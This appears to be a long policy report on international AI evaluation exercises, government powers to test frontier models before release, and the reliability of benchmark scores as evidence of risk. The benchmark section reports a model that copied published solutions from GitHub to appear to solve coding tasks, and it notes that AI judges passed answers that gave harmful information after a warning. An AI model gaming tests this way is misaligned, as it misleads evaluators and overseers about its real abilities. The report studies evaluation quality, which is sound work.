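National AI institutes have tried to develop common methods through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network has published three joint testing exercises, which ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The participants mainly wanted to learn about testing, not to rank models.

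*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, in which institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, including some from AILuminate. Singapore ran the main tests, and each institute had people check the answers in the languages they knew.

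The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed about 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages they disagreed about 5% or less. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted the warning. For example, one user claimed to have a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The AI judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human reviewer did not.

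The same prompt, once translated, can also measure different things in different legal systems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers worked in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so for them a helpful answer was harmless.

The third exercise, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Human reviewers judged that one agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and another in 23% to 41%. Relying on the AI judges alone could therefore produce errors as large as the gap between the two agents.

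Human reviewers also disagreed about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, which some considered a leak. The institutes had to decide how to score an agent that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for partly complying, but an AI judge sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete.

Acceptable behaviour was much rarer in the exercise with agents than in the earlier one with chatbots. This may mean that agents are harder to make safe. But although the same network ran both exercises with many of the same staff, Seah and colleagues cautioned against comparing the results directly because the models, subjects and amounts of data had changed.

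In another part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested how well two more models could solve hacking challenges. They agreed on a baseline and changed one setting at a time. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, an easier one with 79. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Rewording the instructions or removing a single software tool made no significant difference.

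Chance strongly affected the results. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every task. On the Intercode benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. A laboratory that ran it only once would get partly random results on about half the tasks. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so testers may not need ten.

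Two laboratories could report the same temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and still have tested under different conditions. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's, probably because the second model had additional settings that limited its randomness.

The United States and China, where companies train most frontier models, did not take part in the network's second and third exercises, its two most recent published attempts to agree on methods. But the testers of hacking skills used a version of Cybench that the US testing centre had prepared.

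### One standard or several

These results are one argument for a single standard. If every laboratory used the same requests, number of attempts and judge, differences between scores would be more likely to reflect differences between models. Developers would pay for one test instead of several, and could not try five and advertise only the best score. Countries without a large testing institute could rely on results from elsewhere. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology complained that institutions had not agreed on methods, datasets or measures, which made their results hard to compare. It wants the industry to build a shared system of safety benchmarks. The academy has an interest in the outcome because it helps lead the industry alliance that runs one such benchmark.

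The main objection is that developers can prepare for a known test, which is why Scale AI kept DualChem's questions private. China's 2025 standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again. This is a sensible way to repair faults, but the standard does not require providers to keep those questions out of the assessment, so a model could pass on questions already used to improve it. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

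MLCommons, like Scale, keeps its official prompts hidden, so outsiders cannot check whether the requests are really harmful, the way the Microsoft researchers checked the dating-app question. A developer that submits many versions of a model can still learn from the grades what kinds of answers score well.

Relying on one test also leaves its blind spots uncovered. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models. If a second test with different questions and judges also missed 20%, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only 4% of dangerous models would get past both. If a second laboratory repeated the first test instead, it would miss nearly all the same models. Real tests share some weaknesses, so a different second test would help less than this example suggests, but it would almost always help somewhat.

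Whoever writes the single standard also decides what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, progressed from labelling answers to writing tasks about fraud and impersonation, but the reports do not document it running a model. If one body wrote the only accepted test, it could leave out dangers that mattered mostly elsewhere. Another argument for varied tests appears in the Chinese academy's own report, which notes that AI risks depend heavily on how people use a system and are difficult to reproduce, making a uniform detection method hard to build.

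A single test standard works best for common failures, such as insulting or false answers from an ordinary chatbot. A fixed sample can measure these well, and a developer who trains against a broad set of questions will probably reduce them in real use too. A single standard works badly for rare and severe failures, because the attackers who matter will avoid the routes it covers. A regulator learns more about those failures from several skilled teams that choose their own methods.

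Common reporting rules offer a compromise. Laboratories would use different tests but describe them in the same way. The measurement studies and joint exercises suggest that each report should include at least:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active;
- the harms that counted, with a separate result for each;
- the number of requests, the attempts at each one and the result of every attempt;
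- the judge, and how often people disagreed with it about that particular model;
- the testers' time, tools and access.

Recording every attempt would resolve the dispute between the two laboratories in the earlier example. The second laboratory's records would show that about two of its first attempts at each of the 200 requests had succeeded, so readers would see that both laboratories had found the same weakness. The longer test is more informative if its records are complete, because the first laboratory's data could not show what happens after 100 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that laboratories often cannot correct a comparison afterwards because they did not keep such detailed records.

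AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions instead of prescribing a test, according to Adan and colleagues. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how their results are presented. In the hacking exercise, each institute ran the same baseline before trying its own variations, which is one way to make results more comparable. National institutes could do this routinely, with a small shared test to link their results and separate tests to search for different faults.

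Reporting rules would let readers see when a developer had chosen an easy test, but would not stop it from choosing one. Full records of successful attacks would help criminals, so laboratories would have to give some details only to regulators. Governments would still disagree about which answers are harmful, but if reports gave separate results for each harm, an official in Brussels could set aside a Chinese provider's questions about subversion and look only at its results on privacy.

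## Who has the authority to test a model before release

Good test methods help a regulator only if officials can get access to the model. How much officials can do before release depends on whether they can ask the developer for access, demand access, publish their findings, and block the release. In December 2026 the American and British testing bodies could ask for access but could not demand it. The EU AI Office had gained the power to demand it four months earlier. The US Commerce Department, rather than any of these three bodies, took the most drastic action of the year when it used an export law to take two models offline.

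### The four powers

Testers need no statute to ask a developer for access to a model, but the developer then decides whether to agree, which version to hand over and when, and it can end the arrangement. If testers have the legal power to demand access, the developer faces a penalty for refusing. Publishing a finding lets customers, investors and other governments act on it when the testers cannot. Blocking a release keeps the model off the market, at least for a while.

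Suppose testers find that Heron, the imaginary model from Larkfield, gives competent help with cyberattacks. If they can only ask for access, they can report the fault to Larkfield and hope it delays the launch. If they can also publish their findings, they can warn the public, though a detailed warning may help attackers too. The power to demand access would have ensured that they got the right version of Heron, but they would need the power to block a release to stop Larkfield from launching it.

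| Body | Ask | Demand | Publish | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Yes | No | Reportedly told to stop in June 2026 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Within confidentiality rules | Can seek restriction or withdrawal, with fines for refusal |

CAISI, the American testing centre, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it models before release since 2024, and three more companies signed agreements in May 2026. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cited these agreements as evidence that the government did not need coercive powers. But *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) pointed out that the earlier agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the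 tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The UK AI Security Institute has more money and a longer public record, but its legal position is no stronger. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that a parliamentary committee found that the institute has no statutory power and that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent their release.

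In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that an American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to certain US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

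Anthropic's representative told a Commons hearing that the company would withdraw a model if the institute or the intelligence services produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt training or deployment of a model it controlled. Both warned that their companies do not fully control models running on other firms' infrastructure.

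The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can require documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine.

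A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model in Europe. It is unclear whether officials could demand access to a model before its release, even if the developer has already notified them of it. Of the governments discussed here, only China's routinely tests services before launch and rejects some, whether or not its filing system is legally a licence.

### Executive Order 14409

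In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. By May, the White House had drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days of access to such models. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days.

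The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which was to work as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
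3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer. The trigger concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify.

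The framework does not give the government power to compel developers to take part. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. De Mooy, a policy consultant, notes that an executive order can create new compulsory duties or penalties only under powers that Congress has already granted. The Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, may provide such powers, but the order does not invoke it. The Congressional Research Service therefore warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

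### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government used a much stronger power against Anthropic after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

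*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained the probable legal route. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to apply for an export licence, without the usual public consultation. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

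Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers compare its legal citations with the rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the provision Commerce cited fit the order poorly. The provision concerned military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

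The larger doubt is whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything, since the user receives a reply but not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department stated in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Officials could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet giving a foreigner the finished program does not count as a deemed export.

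Rozenshtein also suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That could justify controls on particular answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face. In January 2026, however, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered such access.

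The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding minor and said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some observers said the cause was instead that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

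The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but early access did not prevent the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed which faults would justify taking a model off the market.

The legal technology company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Three days later the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

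### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it opened the model to around 20 companies on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

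OpenAI accepted the limits as the best way to reach a general release within weeks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), however, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

The White House finished its framework in August but kept it secret. De Mooy accepted that governments may reasonably review such models before release and that some test details should stay classified, but objected to secrecy about the procedure. Outsiders could not tell when the 30-day period began, what justified an extension, or what happened when it ended. About 100 organisations had early access, but officials had not published how they chose them. A developer that disagreed with a decision had no known way to appeal.

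Older export rules made obligations public while keeping technical details secret. For encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls but classified its assessment methods. De Mooy proposed a similar approach for AI, with a public screening threshold, a maximum review period, and release by default when that period ended unless officials invoked a named legal power. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority.

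### Whether the voluntary scheme is a licence

The framework was still secret when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The September request about the British institute had already made the last question practical.

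Conner made the main argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which said that officials were deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early, and when the public could have them. In Conner's view, no single step amounted to licensing, but the export order made the later requests hard for a company to refuse. The Center for American Progress leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the June order had set up involuntary preapproval.

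GPT-5.6 did not legally need a licence, since no known rule would have made an open launch on 26 June illegal. The letter of 12 June did require a licence for Fable 5, but only from Anthropic and only for exports. Americans could still lawfully use the model, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to separate them from other users.

It remains unclear whether a developer could refuse in practice. Conner inferred that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But OpenAI's stated reason, that cooperation was the best path to a broad release, is compatible with Conner's reading, because a company that needs officials' goodwill to launch on time is not entirely free to ignore them.

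Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on "super intelligence", later made the threat more explicit. He said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

The pressure has limits. A court might decide that remote access is not an export, which would remove the main threat. The export rules also exempt widely disseminated software, so they are probably a weak tool against open-weight models, and the US government has little leverage over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. But for an American company that sells access to a closed model and cannot keep it offline for weeks, the scheme works much like a licence, without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide. Saif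 Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the approvals were "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

### A standards body funded by the industry

About a month after the shutdown, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models. TechCentral, a South African news site, says it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for the new body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

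At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. The testing body would check them for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive behaviour, such as attempts to get around safeguards, and would update its tests every quarter, according to Business Standard. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less advanced models from start-ups and universities.

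Under this design, developers would have a published test to prepare for, and faults found after release would go through a repair process instead of prompting a sudden order. An industry-funded body could also pay for scarce experts more easily than a small government office. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected that voluntary compliance produces "a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed out that international financial standards worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis's second stage would meet this objection only if Congress or a regulator made the tests compulsory, and Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The body would also depend on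 money from the companies whose launches it might delay, a risk that an independent board reduces but does not remove.

The plan would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. If officials disagreed with the standards body about a model, they could still act as they did in June. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that the order could now be used at any time against any company that became inconvenient.

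### An agency with power to block

In an essay published days before the export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft should be able to block the deployment of a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power under a fair and transparent statutory process, but said the process behind the order had been neither fair nor transparent.

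A statute could settle in advance what evidence officials need, how quickly they must decide and who hears an appeal, all of which the June letter left open. It would also apply to every developer above the threshold, including those who would not volunteer. Rozenshtein, writing from a legal perspective, similarly concluded that Congress must write meaningful standards if Washington is to switch models on and off.

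Part of the difficulty is speed. Congress would have to pass the law, and the agency would then have to write rules for models that change every few months. Ordinary rule-making is too slow for that, but exempting the agency from it would remove some of the protection against arbitrary decisions that Amodei wants. There is also political resistance. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI until the end of June, said there would be no AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that the executive order rejected that idea but created a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

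### The British proposal for statutory access

In November 2026 the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the report's list of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, verify developers' claims independently and halt unsafe development. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but they set different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

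The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the rules, with powers to require independent checks, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. A material change to a model or its safeguards would require a new assessment, which would address the problem of registers going out of date as models improve.

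The institute's testers depend on developers' trust, and an engineer may be less open with someone who can ban the product. Separating the institute from the regulator would protect that trust, but only partly, since developers would know that the institute's findings could lead the regulator to act.

Britain's bargaining position is a bigger problem. The leading American developers could respond to a demanding law by launching later in Britain, or not at all. If the White House asked a company to withhold a model until US officials had reviewed it, a British demand for early access would leave the company facing competing demands from two governments. The law would work best for models that a company wanted to sell in Britain and that US officials had already cleared, but the company might release those models elsewhere before Britain had tested them. A model also could not be recalled once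 its weights were published, which the committee listed among its ten weaknesses.

The UK government has moved more cautiously. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit. As IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* describes them, the safeguards do not explicitly give a regulator the power to stop a release. Burnham hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

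### The case against compulsory review

Opponents first argue that compulsion is unnecessary because the leading American developers already give CAISI their models voluntarily and have commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. This argument was weaker in June than in May, because the export order makes it hard to know how many companies would still cooperate without a threat. Voluntary testing also reaches only the companies that agree to it.

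A second argument is that officials would abuse the power. The James Madison Institute imagined a government holding back a model until its developer explained why the model's answers contradicted federal policy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a future administration could punish a company whose model it considered "too woke" or biased. People use AI to write and find information, so a government that controls releases could also control speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. It is unclear whether model weights themselves count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argued that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

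Officials could abuse a licensing law, but they can also abuse their power without one. Cato itself complained that the executive could already impose heavy sanctions without a specific statute or fixed rules to bind it. A narrow law with published criteria and access to the courts might leave officials with less discretion than they had in June. An opponent could answer that the law would make intervention routine when it is now occasional and legally doubtful, and that a later Congress could widen the law. That is a good reason to limit it to severe risks that testers can demonstrate, and to exclude the opinions in a model's output from the review.

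The third concern is delay. Stratfor argued that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delay also keeps a model from people who would use it to find and fix software flaws. The harm depends on how long the review lasts and who gets early access. GPT-5.6 became generally available 12 days after its preview began, a modest delay for most customers. A review that officials could extend indefinitely would be much more harmful.

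### Institutions without enough testers

A legal power to test models is of little use to an office that cannot carry out the tests. The World Internet Conference used 22 indicators in six areas to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. Most were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation, verification or holding companies accountable. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or reporting incidents.

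The study did not aim to rank countries, and since it relied on public information, it could miss classified or informal work such as the unpublished American framework. But its general finding is plausible, because a government can create an office by decree, whereas hiring and training skilled testers takes years. Khan made the same criticism of the US administration, saying it had not hired the experts it needed. The Commons committee found that the British institute's work depends on attracting talent and on developers' cooperation.

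Time matters as much as staff. Even the experienced British testers had not finished evaluating Fable 5 when it went on sale. If a new regulator had a legal right to 30 days' access but only a handful of testers, it would probably have to rely on the developer's results for most of the risks it was supposed to check.

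## Whether benchmark scores are credible evidence of risk

A regulator with few testers depends largely on developers' own results, many of which are benchmark scores. Inferring from a score what could happen when people use the model requires several assumptions, and studies from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt each of them.

### From a score to a claim about harm

Suppose Larkfield's imaginary model, Heron, correctly answers 80% of 500 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Larkfield concludes that Heron could help a novice make a biological weapon. The conclusion depends on five premises:

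- The questions are sound, with correct reference answers and fair scoring.
- Heron had not seen the questions or answers before the test.
- The score reflects knowledge of laboratory work, and not something else, such as skill at guessing what examiners want.
- Heron behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use.
- A would-be attacker needs this knowledge and could not easily get it elsewhere.

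If the five premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%. The first four matter just as much when a developer cites a low score as reassurance.

Benchmark errors can raise or lower the estimate of risk. If faulty questions cause correct answers to be marked wrong, a model looks less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is, while leaked questions make it look more capable. In a benchmark of safe behaviour, where a higher score means lower risk, leaked questions make the model look safer.

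### Faulty questions in a carefully checked test

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming for about 18 months. It gave a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests checked whether the model's repair worked. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The company used the scores partly to track abilities covered by its safety framework.

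In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a hidden test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

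The audit covered problems that were hard for o3, so the faulty share is probably lower across the whole benchmark than in the audited set. About 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slowdown could have come from the models or from the test.

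OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), it withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. An outsider who audited the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*).

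Science benchmarks have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six physics benchmarks they checked. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found 16 had wrong or physically impossible reference answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models tested got the same 107 medical questions wrong. Some of these questions look defective, including one that refers to a missing picture, though no independent clinician confirmed the faults.

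In the physics study, the faults made models look substantially weaker than they were. Underestimating a model is more worrying for a regulator than overestimating it, because it hides dangerous ability. But a regulator cannot adjust every score upwards, because faults can also inflate scores. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a new system for storing data temporarily but tested only how it handled errors, so a version that stored nothing could pass.

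### Leaked answers and chance errors

Contamination means that a model was exposed to the test material before the test. OpenAI checked for it by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. This could have happened without cheating, because the fixes are public and developers train models on public code.

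Contamination and faulty questions can reinforce each other, because a question with an unstated requirement favours a model that was trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report did not mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

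A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, which hosted the solutions, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because of copying.

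A simple calculation shows how much leaks can matter. Suppose a fifth of the questions have leaked, and a model with a true success rate of 60% answers all the leaked ones correctly:

(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 60%) = 68%

The leak raises this model's score by eight points, so a better model with a true rate of 65% and no leaked answers would rank below it.

Chance also affects scores, because the questions are only a sample of those that the testers could have asked. For a success rate *p* on *n* independently sampled questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

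1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Heron's score of 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so its true rate plausibly lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. If a second model scored 80% on a separate sample of 500, the margin of error for the difference between the two scores would be about five points. This margin is usually narrower when both models answer the same questions.

The margin of error does not account for leaked questions. The 95% range around the inflated score of 68% runs from about 64% to 72% on 500 questions, which excludes the true rate of 60%. With 50,000 questions, the range would be much narrower but still centred on 68%. Finding out which 100 questions leaked is difficult, but a developer that knows can drop them and score the other 400. The estimate then returns to about 60%, with a margin of 4.8 points, compared with 4.3 points for 500 questions with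 no leaks.

### Whether the score reflects the named ability

A test may measure the wrong thing, and so lack construct validity, even if its questions are sound and secret. The concept of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure a personality trait directly and have to infer it from people's answers.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and defended its conclusions. The main findings were:

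| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they measured | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |
| Reused human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. Benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often target qualities such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed meaning.

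The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Because the exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, a high score would not predict how a language model handles large numbers. A biology benchmark built from university exams could mislead in the same way, because exams rarely include questions about what to do when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

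The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that developers use for safety decisions. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that nearly every benchmark had at least one weakness.

### Why a safety score can rise with general ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists use on tests. Scores on tests of the same trait should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other traits (discriminant validity). A safety benchmark lacks discriminant validity if its scores closely follow those of ordinary mathematics or programming tests.

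A model's general capability might affect its score on a safety benchmark. A model that knows more facts makes fewer false statements, so it does better on a test of truthfulness even if nobody has made it more honest. A model that reads more carefully is better at spotting disguised harmful requests. Low capability can also raise a score, because a weak model may fail to complete a harmful task only through lack of skill and be rated as safe.

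The usual mathematical description is a latent factor model, which treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden qualities plus noise. Suppose a safety benchmark works like this, with every quantity measured in standard deviations:

safety score = 0.9 × general ability + 0.3 × safety itself + noise

If general ability and safety are independent, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in benchmark scores between models (0.9 squared) and safety for 9%. A developer who raises a model's general ability by one standard deviation and does nothing about safety gains 0.9 on the benchmark, while one who improves safety by the same amount gains only 0.3. The first developer could honestly report the largest safety improvement in the industry while releasing a more dangerous model, because greater general ability also makes misuse more effective.

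Some safety measures avoid this problem. In the British institute's contest data, described earlier, resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly linked to general ability. A regulator can check a measure by plotting safety scores against general scores for many models and estimating how much of a new model's safety score its general ability predicts. With only a dozen frontier models to compare, the estimate will be rough.

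### Scores near the top of the scale

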